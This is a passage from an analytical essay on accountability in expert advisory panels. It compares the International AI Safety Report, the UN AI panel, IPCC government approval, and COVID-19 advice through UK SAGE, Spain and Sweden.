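The interim edition mostly covered disagreement among AI experts in general. It reported that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. It attributed disagreement about the most serious risks to different expectations about how fast AI would advance, what society would do to limit the risks and how well those measures would work. This explanation is useful to a minister, who can influence at least one of the three. But readers can't tell how many people "some experts" refers to, or whether any of them helped to write the report.

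Chairs may worry that open disagreement will overshadow what a panel agrees on. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* gives them some reason to worry, because it opened with the experts' differences and only later mentioned their broad agreement that governments should prioritise understanding AI's impact. However, the headline was accurate, and a government that learned in 2024 that experts were divided was correctly informed.

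For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added forecasts and more specific scenarios, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. This was an improvement, but they still write in the executive summary that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically. Those three possibilities cover almost everything that could happen. Attaching a probability to each would let readers check the forecast later and see how much the experts differed.

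The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a stronger duty to report disagreement, because its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. In the disclaimer to its preliminary report, the panel called the content a "broad consensus" and said that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". It added that the members' agreement was "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous".

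This wording fits very different levels of disagreement. In a report with 100 findings, all 40 members might accept 99 and split evenly on the last. Or ten members might reject each finding, so that the average member disagrees with 25 of them. The wording also lets any member avoid blame for a finding that turns out to be badly wrong, because they can say they did not endorse it and nobody can check.

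Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had smoothed over its internal disagreements. They asked it to define what counts as consensus, explain how it handles minority positions and use calibrated confidence language. The panel's September brief mentioned that experts were split over human extinction, but not how the panel's own members were divided.

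The preliminary report makes the request for confidence language easy to justify. In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Members could accept the word "may" whether they put the chance at 1%, 30% or 90%.

### Should dissenters sign their own statements?

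A panel could go further than the Safety Report's procedure and let any member publish a signed minority view beside the consensus statement, as judges on many courts already do. Critics object that this would slow the panel down, give fringe views too much weight and let governments pick whichever expert they like.

Delay is a concern in an emergency, as Hallett found, but most of it comes from negotiation. A dissenter writes a minority view alone, so the panel doesn't have to agree on its wording. SAGE could have sent out its minutes on time and given participants 24 hours to add dissents of up to 200 words. Allowing dissent might save time, because a member who can write a separate statement has less reason to argue over the panel's wording. For a panel that reports once a year, a few extra days hardly matter.

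The worry about fringe views has better evidence. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, studied articles on global warming in leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that it was entirely natural, although most climate scientists held the first view. The press could likewise give one dissenter on a panel of 40 as much attention as the other 39 members. But journalists found those climate sceptics without relying on signed minority views in IPCC reports. Scientists outside a panel can also publish their own statement, as those behind the Great Barrington Declaration against lockdowns did in October 2020.

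A panel can reduce this problem by printing the number of members on each side and the majority's reply. "One member disagrees, and 39 have answered her argument below" is harder to misrepresent than silence. Requiring a minimum number of signatures could exclude the most valuable dissents, because on a panel that covers everything from agriculture to cybersecurity, the one member who objects to a finding may be the only specialist in the subject.

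Van-Tam's concern that politicians would rely on a single expert is the hardest to answer. A minister who wants to do nothing will welcome a signed statement that the risk is exaggerated, and an AI company could quote a dissent by one of its own employees in its lobbying. The panel should therefore print each dissenter's relevant interests beside the statement. Ministers who prefer a minority view would at least be choosing in public, with the majority's reply on the same page, and a parliament could ask them why that reply did not convince them. If nobody requires ministers to answer, this protection is weak, and signed dissents might mostly give them an excuse for inaction.

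Signing also carries personal risks. Scientists received threats during the pandemic, and some members of an international panel live under governments that punish public disagreement. A panel could let dissenting members give their names only to the co-chairs, who would confirm that the dissent came from a member.

Signed dissent is useful mainly because it makes the other members responsible for the consensus. In the earlier example of a 40-member panel, everyone stayed silent because objecting took one unit of effort and saved a member only 0.5 units of blame on average. If a recorded dissent frees the member from blame even when the panel still makes the error, objecting saves the member's full share of 2.5 units, which is worth the effort.

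Members might then dissent from everything to protect themselves. To discourage this, the panel could require dissenters to give reasons and hold them answerable for the quality of those reasons, as it holds the majority answerable for the consensus. Frequent dissent would not make a member look prudent if most of the objections turned out to be wrong.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could try this in its next annual report, which it plans to publish in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. It could collect its members' private estimates on the ten or so findings that matter most to governments, print the spread of answers and invite signed dissents. It could then state in the disclaimer that every member endorses the findings except where noted. If a finding proved wrong, the General Assembly would know which members had endorsed it.

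## Whether governments approve the text

Signed findings would show which experts stood behind a report, but they would not commit any government to it. The IPCC seeks that commitment by having its member governments approve the summary of each report line by line before publication. A government that has approved the wording can't easily disown it later. However, governments can insist on removing wording during approval, and readers of the finished summary can't see what was removed or who objected.

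### How the IPCC approves a report

The IPCC (2013) sets out the steps in an appendix to its governing principles. Participants in a scoping meeting draft an outline, and the member governments decide whether to commission the report and agree its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The elected experts who run the relevant working group select the authors and may include people whom nobody nominated.

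Other experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review the second draft for at least eight weeks. Governments also send written comments on a later draft of the Summary for Policymakers, a short document for officials, and then meet to go through it line by line.

Governments "approve" this summary, meaning they have discussed and agreed every line. They only "accept" the chapters behind it, meaning they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not agreed each line. The lead authors remain responsible for what the chapters say. After acceptance, they may make substantive changes only to keep a chapter consistent with the summary, although one would expect the summary to follow the chapters. They must list those changes in writing.

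The authors attend the approval session and can resist wording that contradicts their chapters. Under the rule on approval, the coordinating lead authors, who lead the work on each chapter, "should be consulted" to make sure the summary matches the report, but the rule gives authors no veto. Their power seems to rest mostly on custom and on the embarrassment a government would face if they disowned the summary.

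In the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, who co-chaired one of the working groups, compared the process to a pair of valves. Scientists have a two-way valve that lets them move findings into or out of the summary, while governments have a one-way valve that only lets them move findings out. He thought this helped explain why IPCC findings "always feel so measured and carefully couched".

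Governments also add words, so Field's image is a little too simple. The Conversation (2024) reports that during the sixth assessment, the session on the mitigation report, which covers cutting emissions, overran by two days, and the summary grew substantially as governments elaborated on its findings.

### The missing income groups

The best-documented removal took place in Berlin in April 2014, when delegates from 107 countries met to approve the mitigation summary of the fifth assessment. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) describes the session almost sentence by sentence.

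The draft summary sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed how the emissions of each had grown. The authors defended this choice by arguing that researchers widely used income, that it was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, and that four groups separated the countries best. They also argued that a split between developed and developing countries would hide the poorest ones, whose emissions were still low.

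Several developing countries objected. Some said that a World Bank category had no relevance to climate change, that grouping countries by their income at one point in time biased the results, and that income did not "capture history". The last complaint had some merit, since rich countries had been emitting for much longer. The objectors were also worried about the coming negotiations for a new climate agreement, due in Paris in 2015, where negotiators would have the summary in front of them. Pidcock (2014), in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*, explained that emissions from upper-middle-income countries had risen quickly over the previous decade, while those of industrialised countries had begun to level off.

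A smaller "contact group" of delegates and authors argued about the categories over three days. On the last day, the authors offered a compromise that kept four similar groups but confined the word "income" to a footnote on methods. Several countries rejected it. That Friday evening, Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the three co-chairs, proposed deleting the figures, and the delegates agreed. They removed three figures that used income groups and one that used regions.

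The group then tried to agree on text to replace them. When delegates could not agree on names for the groups of countries, the authors themselves proposed deleting two paragraphs and part of a third, because phrases such as "some other countries" were uninformative. One country asked to keep references to the chapters where the missing material could be found. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt were among those that opposed this, and the delegates eventually removed the references to chapters 1.3 and 5.3 as well.

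One of the deleted figures also compared the emissions that countries produce with the emissions caused by what they consume. Its loss may even have hurt some of the objectors, because counting emissions by consumption assigns rich importers part of the pollution from factories in countries such as China.

Authors who took part disagreed about what the episode meant. Howard (2014) collected several of their accounts in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*. David Victor, a lead author, named Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia as objectors and said that governments with the power to approve a summary will use that power to keep out anything "politically inconvenient". Charles Kolstad, another author, said there was a perception that the summary was a censored version of what the authors had written, but he thought it would be a mistake to move policymakers away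 from the process. Edenhofer and his colleague Jan Minx wrote that some governments had feared the classification would disadvantage them in the coming negotiations.

Navroz Dubash and two other lead authors defended government approval in *Political implications of data presentation*. They argued that approval is what distinguishes the IPCC's reports from many other technical reports, and that shielding scientists from governments would make the summary less relevant to policy. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more and earlier. Victor doubted that this would have helped in Berlin, because almost none of the 38,000 review comments gave any hint of the fight over country data.

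The same summary's section on international cooperation fared worse. Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist who co-led the chapter behind it, complained to the co-chairs in a letter he later published. Stavins (2014), in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, wrote that a contact group started on the section at about 11 p.m. on the final Friday and deleted almost 75% of it in two hours. Many of the delegates were also climate negotiators, so he thought they had a conflict of interest in judging research on their own negotiations.

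The co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014) that the authors had also agreed to the approved text and that the summary was scientifically credible. They are probably right that the remaining text was accurate, but Stavins mainly objected to what was missing, and an accurate summary can still leave out most of what its authors found.

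Both sides agreed that governments had not changed the chapters or the longer technical summary. A specialist could still find everything there. But the full report had more than 2,000 pages and the summary had 33, and without the references a busy official would not have known there was anything to look for.

### Ownership and blame

When governments approve a report, they share ownership of its findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told an audience in 2009 that "your own governments" had approved the latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly account of the procedure, quotes him and adds that people generally expect the statements to go unquestioned once governments have approved them.

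This is useful to a forum such as a parliament. If a minister says the evidence on rising sea levels was too uncertain to act on, a member can reply that the minister's own delegation agreed to a sentence calling the rise "very likely". The minister then has to explain the decision instead of disputing the science. Agreeing that a harm is likely still does not oblige a government to act on it.

Omissions are much harder to attribute to anyone. *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* names the countries that spoke in the full session, but for the contact group on income categories it mostly refers to "some countries" or "a number of developing countries". Victor's list of objectors supplied some of the missing names. A co-chair and the authors formally proposed deleting the material, so a government that had refused every alternative could truthfully say that scientists had asked for the cut. On international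 cooperation, Stavins thought that nearly all the delegates had behaved in the same way and that no particular country was responsible, so blame was diffused even though everyone in the room knew what was happening.

Smaller changes attract even less notice. At the same session, delegates accepted China's suggestion to delete a statement that "higher temperatures cannot be excluded due to climate response uncertainties". They also accepted Brazil's proposal to drop the word "risks" from a sentence about large-scale bioenergy, which left only "concerns". Neither change caused a public argument, and a reader of the final text would have no reason to suspect either.

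These interventions fit a wider pattern in which states try to influence the statement of scientific consensus to suit their bargaining positions on climate. Hai (2025) showed this in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, using newly digitised records of IPCC negotiations.

Such efforts have a lot of power because every government must agree, so a finding can disappear even if 99% of them are content with it. Suppose each of the 107 delegations in Berlin had a 1% chance of rejecting a particular sentence, independently of the others. The chance that nobody rejected it would be 0.99 to the power of 107, or about 34%. In reality, delegates persuade one another and authors find new wording, so far more than a third of sentences survive.

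The IPCC could make omissions easier to trace with little extra work. It already publishes the drafts, the written review comments and the authors' responses once governments have accepted a report. It could add a list of every passage deleted during approval, showing which countries asked for each deletion and why. Some governments would do more of their bargaining in private, but those that wanted to defend a deletion could do so openly.

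### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Governments control the timetable as well as the text. Since 2024, they have failed at six meetings in a row to agree when to publish the three main reports of the seventh assessment, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many countries want all three in time for the second "global stocktake", a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal in asking for the reports on impacts and mitigation to come later.

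At the sixth meeting, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates narrowed the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. Two would deliver all three reports by October 2028, and the other two would push one or two reports into 2029. The delegates could not choose, and Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended the session.

There is a reasonable case for the slower timetables. Bomzan, who writes for the advocacy group Third World Network, points out that the IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, which would leave them less than three years. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the countries favoring slower timetables want more time for governments to review the drafts. A ministry with two climate specialists needs that time more than one with fifty. But a government that just wanted a weaker stocktake could make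 the same argument, and outsiders would struggle to tell which motive it had.

The resumed session, held online, ended early on 4 December 2026 with a budget for 2027 but no timetable. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments put off the timetable decision until a March meeting in Singapore. Skea had warned in April that the reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed a schedule before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a delay have largely got one. They didn't have to vote for it, because under consensus a government can delay a report by rejecting every earlier date.

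The UN AI Panel is less exposed to this tactic because its founding resolution requires a report every year, so nobody has to agree on a new schedule each time.

### A chair with the last word

Governments do not approve the text of the International AI Safety Report. Under the UK government's procedure for the first report, the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, had final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording, as well as "ultimate responsibility" for the result. Experts nominated by governments were to meet at least twice during the work on each report and comment on drafts. They could record their disagreement with a sentence but could not remove it.

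This arrangement is fast. The interim edition came out six months after the Bletchley summit, whereas IPCC rules normally set aside about 16 weeks for the two main rounds of review alone. Omissions are also easy to trace to Bengio, who either made or accepted them.

The arrangement lacks a forum with the right to ask him about them. The procedure also did not require him to publish the nominees' comments or his replies. An annual public hearing before the nominees would provide part of what is missing without giving any government control of the text.

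The report also depends heavily on the judgment of one person, the Chair, who can underestimate a risk and overrule everyone who notices. The IPCC's procedure protects against that, because hundreds of authors and reviewers would have to make the same mistake.

Governments have little ownership of the Safety Report because the procedure had no step for them to endorse or reject the text, and nominating an expert did not commit them to any finding. A minister from any nominating country can praise the report at a summit and later describe it as the opinion of some independent scientists. But a government that dislikes the report cannot delay its publication by withholding support.

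### The UN's compromise

When governments negotiated the UN AI Panel in 2025, they argued about how closely it should follow the IPCC's model. According to Tony Oweke's analysis for CFR, the developing countries he represented wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance, but richer countries refused.

Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself. Oweke writes that the several UN agencies working on AI compete for mandates and shrinking donations, sometimes by giving governments self-serving advice about procedure. Member states therefore meant to limit the UN's role to administration and logistics, and preferred to draw staff support from several agencies rather than from the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone.

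The panel's design falls between the other two. Governments set the panel's mandate, appointed its members and can question its co-chairs, but they do not approve its reports. They could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they adopted what Oweke calls a "vague resolution". This left the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write and apply the panel's rules on preparing reports and on conflicts of interest.

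In June 2026, the co-chairs described some of their working methods to the General Assembly, including how members had chosen their drafting groups and who could see documents. An oral description helps, but the Assembly can't easily hold the panel to rules that the panel can rewrite. The Assembly could use its 2027 review to ask for written rules and advance notice of any changes, while leaving the text of the reports entirely to the experts.

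Keeping governments away from the text does not remove all national influence. Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias a report. Some of the UN panel's members work for public institutions in their own countries.

### Amendment by two-thirds

Researchers linked to Oxford University proposed a different compromise during the negotiations. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) responded to a March 2025 draft that would have created a committee of 20 experts alongside a 40-member advisory committee. They suggested turning the advisory committee into a council of 40 states that the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms.

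The experts would write the annual report, and their text would stand unless the council changed it. Any state on the council could record its dissent in a footnote. The council would need a two-thirds majority to change the wording, or to approve the whole report if it could not reach consensus. Morse and colleagues compared the footnotes to the reservations that states attach to treaties, and noted that the General Assembly already requires two-thirds for its most important decisions. They chose voting over IPCC-style consensus mainly because an annual report on a fast-moving subject cannot wait for everyone to agree.

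Had this rule applied in Berlin, the objectors would have needed two-thirds of the council, or 27 of 40 votes, to delete the income figures. They probably would not have got them, since countries as varied as Austria, Madagascar, Mexico and Saint Lucia were unhappy about the deletion. The figures would then have stayed, and the objectors could have explained in a footnote why they considered income a poor way to group countries.

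The Oxford plan has a serious weakness, though, because 27 of the council's 40 governments could overrule the experts and insert a sentence that every expert considered false. At the IPCC, governments can block a finding, but they need the authors' cooperation to replace it. If seats on the council mirrored the UN's membership, the bloc of 134 developing countries would hold about 28, just enough to amend anything if its members voted together. They often would not vote together, as Berlin showed, but scientists should not have to rely on that.

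Approval of the whole report creates another difficulty, because fourteen states could withhold their votes until a finding is removed. Morse and colleagues partly guard against this by having the working groups publish their own reports first, as preliminary drafts, so that anyone could compare the original finding with the final version.

The table compares how the four designs would perform.

| Design | Speed | Ownership by governments | Candour | Traceability |
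|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Six to seven years per cycle | Strong, for the approved summary | One government can block a finding | Good for written comments, poor for closed meetings |
| International AI Safety Report | About a year between full reports | Weak | No government veto, but much depends on the Chair | Good, since one person settles the wording |
| UN AI Panel | One report a year, plus briefs | Weak | No government veto | Poor unless members record their views |
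| Oxford proposal | One report a year | Moderate | 27 of 40 governments can rewrite a finding | Good for footnotes, and for amendments if the council publishes its votes |

Line-by-line approval would work badly for AI. It gives governments ownership of a text, which is most valuable when the findings stay true for years, as many climate findings do. A sentence about what AI agents can do might be out of date before 193 governments had agreed on it. Requiring unanimity would also have let the United States, which voted against appointing the UN AI Panel, block the panel's findings on the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries.

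The best part of the Oxford proposal is the footnotes, which would work even if governments couldn't amend the text. The UN AI Panel could finish its text, send it to all member states and give them 30 days to submit a short signed objection to any finding. It would then publish the report on time with the objections attached. IPCC technical papers are a precedent, since they can include a footnote recording differing views that emerge from the final government review.

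A government that did not object to the report would not be as committed to it as IPCC members are to a summary they have approved. Many small ministries would stay silent because they had nobody to read it. But a large government with its own AI institute would not have that excuse. If its minister later claimed that a warning had been unconvincing from the start, parliament could ask why the government had not objected.

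## How COVID-19 advice became policy

After a panel finishes its advice, someone in government has to decide what to do with it. In the UK during the pandemic, ministers and scientists appeared together on television to explain these decisions, and viewers often could not tell who had decided what.

### From SAGE to ministers

SAGE's advice reached ministers through its co-chairs, Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty. *How did UK policy making in the Covid-19 response use science?*, a study based on 93 interviews with ten scientific advisers, describes how SAGE agreed on the evidence and left Vallance and Whitty to draft the advice. The interviews began in February 2020, so hindsight had little influence on the answers, but many of the quotations come from one anonymous adviser.

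SAGE was supposed to report to COBR, the government's emergency committee. In mid-March 2020, the government set up new ministerial groups, and Vallance told the inquiry that until May it was "less clear how science advice was feeding into" them. He and Whitty still briefed 10 Downing Street directly. An inquiry can therefore trace advice from those weeks to the Prime Minister's office more easily than to the other ministers who had to act on it.

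SAGE's participants were told almost nothing about how ministers used their advice. According to the epidemiologist John Edmunds, Vallance and Whitty were "scrupulous about not reporting back" what ministers had discussed. This protected SAGE from political pressure, but James Rubin, who co-chaired the behavioural science sub-group, said that advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". His co-chair, Lucy Yardley, said it was "almost entirely a matter of guesswork" which decisions SAGE had affected and why.

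The devolved governments were little better at keeping in touch with their advisers. Chris Williams, an epidemiologist who advised the Welsh Government, knew a piece of work was finished mainly because officials stopped asking about it. Scotland's chief medical officer, Gregor Smith, attended only 8 of his advisory group's 40 meetings in 2020. Hallett said governments should set up a process for telling advisers how their advice was used.

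Feedback would also have let advisers correct misunderstandings. Vallance wrote in his notes in July 2020 that Boris Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Many other ministers lacked confidence with technical material. Modellers can be held responsible for the quality of a graph, but they can't correct a minister's misreading of it unless someone tells them.

Sometimes the government made its decision before it received the advice. One adviser said in January 2021 that "a couple of times" scientists had worked through the weekend on a government request, and the government announced its decision before they had finished. Ministers may have had good reasons to hurry, but they could not have based those decisions on the advice they had requested.

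### "Following the science"

At the televised press conferences, a minister explained the policy and the chief scientific advisers explained the data. Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020, according to Hallett. Angela McLean, who later succeeded Vallance, thought the staging made the phrase more misleading, because nobody was there to represent the economic or other evidence.

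The phrase misrepresented the decisions, since ministers also had to weigh jobs, schooling, public opinion and practicality. It also misrepresented the science, because SAGE's consensus covered a range of views and changed as evidence came in. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government decision-making, said ministers had used the phrase as a "shield" to hide their part in unpopular decisions. Vallance thought ministers had probably meant to show they were listening to the evidence, but he regretted the wording because "it elided the advice with the policy".

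On 6 March 2020, before the first lockdown, one adviser told interviewers that ministers were free to follow or reject scientific advice as long as they did so openly, but that they could not make their own decisions and then say they were following the advice.

Two senior figures defended the phrase "following the science". Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, denied that it put too much responsibility on scientists. He said that they had offered information as advice, "which politicians then considered and then took a decision". Jason Leitch, Scotland's national clinical director, said, "It was true to say that we were following the science."

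Swann described the procedure correctly, but the complaint was about what the public heard. Leitch's defence is strongest for the first few weeks. Matt Hancock, the UK health secretary, told MPs that in early March ministers had "absolutely" followed the scientific advice. For the pandemic as a whole, he preferred to say "guided by the science", because "following" implied that decisions were automatic.

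Even a government that accepts all its scientific advice still has to choose a policy. *Media Representations of Science during the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of news and social media on the island of Ireland, found that people there could compare two governments that both claimed to base their policies on science but had different policies. This made some people suspect that politicians were using the science selectively. There may have been good reasons for the difference, but science alone could not have fully explained both policies.

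Hallett concluded that the phrase had obscured ministers' accountability by implying that scientists had dictated policy. She also thought it might have contributed to the abuse of scientists. She preferred "informed by the science", though she accepted that this still omits everything else a minister has to consider.

Boris Johnson told the inquiry that he realised the phrase had limits after talking to Whitty on 28 February 2020, because many of the decisions involved moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could settle. All 15 press conferences took place after that date, so if his recollection is right, his government kept using the phrase when he already knew it was inadequate.

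Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's First Minister, gave a better account in April 2020. She said her government would use the best scientific advice it could get, but that "the science will never be exact" and it would also have to make careful judgments. A minister could go further and explain, in about a minute, what SAGE had estimated, what the measure would cost and why they had chosen it. Journalists could then ask about the choice itself.

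The phrase had disappeared from the UK briefings by the end of 2020. *What the COVID-19 pandemic reveals about science, policy and society* attributes this to a loss of credibility, since by then people widely accepted that ministers did not always follow their advisers' recommendations. In September, for instance, the government had resisted the short "circuit breaker" lockdown that its scientific advisers wanted.

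Some scientists also blurred the boundary between advice and policy. The advisers in the interview study mostly wanted to reduce uncertainty and leave the choice of policy to ministers, but one described writing one-page summaries and policy papers that September to persuade the government to act. Infections were rising, so it is hard to blame scientists for this, but they then had a policy to defend as well as the evidence.

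### When a scenario becomes a forecast

A forecast is an estimate of what will probably happen, such as the number of cases next week, while a scenario is an estimate of what would happen under certain conditions, such as the government introducing no new measures. UK officials plan for emergencies using a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst outcome that could realistically occur if nobody took countermeasures.

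In autumn 2020, the government used draft worst-case scenarios as part of its public case for a second lockdown. When the outcome was different, newspapers and some politicians criticised the modellers for bad predictions. Whitty said the scenarios "were not meant to be predictions", but that people often took them that way.

A hypothetical example shows why this is unfair to the modellers. Suppose a country has 10,000 infections a day, and the number doubles every two weeks. Modellers project that it will reach 80,000 after six weeks if the government takes no new measures. If the government imposes a lockdown after two weeks and infections peak at 20,000 a day, the projection may have been exactly right. A critic who mistook the scenario for a forecast would say that it was too high by a factor of four.

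The scenarios also influenced when ministers acted. Several times in 2020, the epidemic exceeded a published worst case and the government then changed its policy. One adviser complained that the worst case was turning into the expected course of the epidemic, because "basically we go up to it and then the government reacts". If the government was waiting for the worst case, modellers who chose a higher one could have delayed a lockdown without meaning to. Nobody had asked them to set a threshold for action, and ministers had not announced one.

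AI panels could have similar trouble. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report uses scenarios, and a minister might quote the most alarming one to justify a new law. If the law works, the report's writers may have to explain why the disaster never happened. They could reduce this risk by stating each scenario's conditions and result in the same sentence, which would make the result harder to quote alone.

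### The missing economic advice

SAGE did not consider the economic effects of restrictions. The government set up no equivalent body for economics and relied mainly on the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the inquiry that the Treasury had no estimate of how many jobs or how much economic activity would be lost with a lockdown or without one. She said there was too much uncertainty about the virus, the measures and people's behaviour.

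This explanation is only partly convincing. Epidemiologists were also unsure how people would behave, but they produced scenarios and explained their limits. The Treasury also took a firm position without a model. In September 2020, a briefing paper for the Chancellor, who runs the Treasury, described a circuit breaker as "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly". It contained no analysis of the economic damage from letting infections rise.

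Officials discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury had enough expertise. In October, Johnson was still asking for "some SERIOUS economic analysis". Hallett found that the Treasury's confidence in its own capability was misplaced. Wales came closer to an economic SAGE when it added a socio-economic sub-group to its advisory group in July 2020. However, Hallett saw little evidence of substantial economic modelling in any of the four nations.

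The government did not publish the economic advice that ministers received. One SAGE participant complained that the group set out its evidence openly, and then the "Treasury looks at their secret book" and says the country can't afford the measure. This secrecy probably made the science look more decisive than it was. In summer 2020, for example, economic considerations strongly influenced the easing of restrictions in England, but the public could read only the scientific advice.

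Hancock defended the secrecy by arguing that civil servants should be able to write papers for Cabinet committees without expecting them to be published soon. This is a reasonable argument for protecting frank opinions on a minister's options, but an estimate of job losses is not an opinion of that kind. The government could have published its estimates while keeping officials' recommendations private.

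Ministers who read a report on AI risk will also hear from officials about economic growth and national security. If ministers publish only the scientific report, a decision to regulate will look like the panel's idea, and the public will not see the reasons for a decision not to regulate.

### Secrecy and Independent SAGE

At first, the government did not publish the scientific advice either. SAGE's established practice was to release its minutes after an emergency had ended, and the Cabinet Office had to approve any change. Officials also worried about security and wanted ministers to be able to consider options in confidence. Most SAGE participants would have welcomed publication.

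Outside scientists objected early. *Domesticating models*, a study of pandemic modelling in the UK media and policy, describes a letter that public health experts led by Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, published in *The Times* on 14 March 2020. They urged the government to share its evidence, data and models. Horton also told the newspaper that ministers' claim to be following the science was "not true".

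That spring David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up Independent SAGE, a group of scientists who assessed the government's strategy and gave their own advice in public. Susan Michie, a behavioural scientist at University College London, said that SAGE's initial secrecy about its members, minutes and reports was the "main reason" for the new group. Independent SAGE had no official role, but its name made it easy to confuse with SAGE. The government could have avoided some of this confusion by publishing SAGE's membership, minutes and reports sooner.

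Vallance started the process that led to publication. The first papers came out on 20 March 2020, and the names of participants who agreed to be identified followed on 4 May. The government published the minutes of all SAGE's meetings on 29 May, six weeks after the last of the 30 press conferences. Journalists who were told in April that ministers were following the science had no minutes to check. After 29 May, SAGE normally published its papers and minutes within two weeks of each meeting.

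Publishing names was riskier than publishing minutes because some scientists received threats. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which provides SAGE's secretariat, told the inquiry that the published list named 150 SAGE participants and left out a few who had asked to remain anonymous. This seems a fair compromise, since readers could still see which kinds of expertise SAGE had used.

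The devolved governments differed widely in how much of their advice they disclosed. Wales published nearly all its advisory group's documents from May 2020. Scotland's group published short summaries from the start but no full minutes until November, and it kept nearly all its advisory papers private. Northern Ireland did not publish its group's minutes or even give them to its Executive Committee. Michelle O'Neill, who shared responsibility for the decisions as deputy First Minister, told the inquiry that she was "unsure, even now" whether her advisers had given their own interpretation of SAGE's work or passed on the views of their UK counterparts.

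Hallett recommended that in future emergencies governments publish scientific, economic and social advice as early as possible, unless there were good reasons not to, such as national security, personal safety, commercial confidentiality or legal privilege. The UK Government (2026) broadly agreed with her recommendations in its response of 25 March 2026. It said that GO-Science would "endeavour to publish as soon as practicably possible", removing sensitive information where necessary.

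The response also contains large reservations. Under 2024 guidance, SAGE will publish its papers and minutes "as and when appropriate". The UK Government said the government of the day would have to weigh the risks of sharing advice against factors including the maturity of the advice and public opinion. Public opinion is a poor reason for secrecy, because ministers are most tempted to withhold advice when it would make their decision unpopular. The UK Government promised to keep reviewing the guidance on technical advice in general, but did not specifically commit to publishing economic advice.

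### Spain's unnamed experts

Spain's government took much longer to name its experts. In May and June 2020, it lifted its lockdown in phases, region by region, with advice from a technical group. At a press conference in early May, Fernando Simón, who headed the health ministry's emergency coordination centre, refused to say who was in the group. The government argued that the experts might come under public pressure, according to Access Info (2020). Access Info had filed a request for the names and pointed out that Spain's public health law required them to be published.

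By July, it was unclear whether a committee had existed at all. In a press release, *Cuca Gamarra replica a Illa que si no hubo Comité de Expertos* (2020), the opposition People's Party said the health ministry had told Spain's Ombudsman that there was no expert committee for lifting the lockdown. Cuca Gamarra, the party's deputy secretary, asked the health minister who had made the decisions, which was a good question even though her party wanted to embarrass the government. The ministry had cited technical reasons for stopping some regions from moving to the next phase, but she argued that without a committee those decisions must have been political.

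A lawyer had also requested the names in May. On 30 November, Spain's transparency council backed the request and gave the ministry ten days to release the names (Leighfield, 2020). The ministry had previously cited the experts' right to privacy, and it now gave each of them a chance to object (Reynolds, 2020). In late December, it named Simón, 13 other experts and an external adviser. Leighfield (2020) described them as the panel that had advised on lifting the lockdown in May and June.

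Simón had therefore declined to name a group he belonged to. The ministry's July statement could still have been accurate in a narrow sense if the ministry regarded the group as a team of its own officials, not a formal committee. But in that case, the minister should have presented the group's judgments as the ministry's own. A regional leader who thought a decision unfair had to wait more than seven months to learn who had given the advice, and by then the lockdown was long over.

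### Sweden's expert agency

In Sweden, the public knew who the experts were, but it was less clear whether the government was in charge. Sweden's Coronavirus Commission (2022), an official inquiry, found that until at least November 2020 the Public Health Agency was "setting the pace" in controlling the disease and the government did not object. The government usually issued the regulations the agency requested, with little delay. In April 2020, it also published a "strategy" on its website, which ministers had never formally adopted and which included the advice to "take the right action at the right time".

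Ministers had pointed to Sweden's administrative tradition, which gives agencies considerable independence. The Coronavirus Commission thought the government could have overcome this obstacle, and the government's later actions support that view. In late autumn 2020, it restricted alcohol sales in restaurants and limited public gatherings to eight people without waiting for the agency to ask. Ministers had led economic policy from the beginning.

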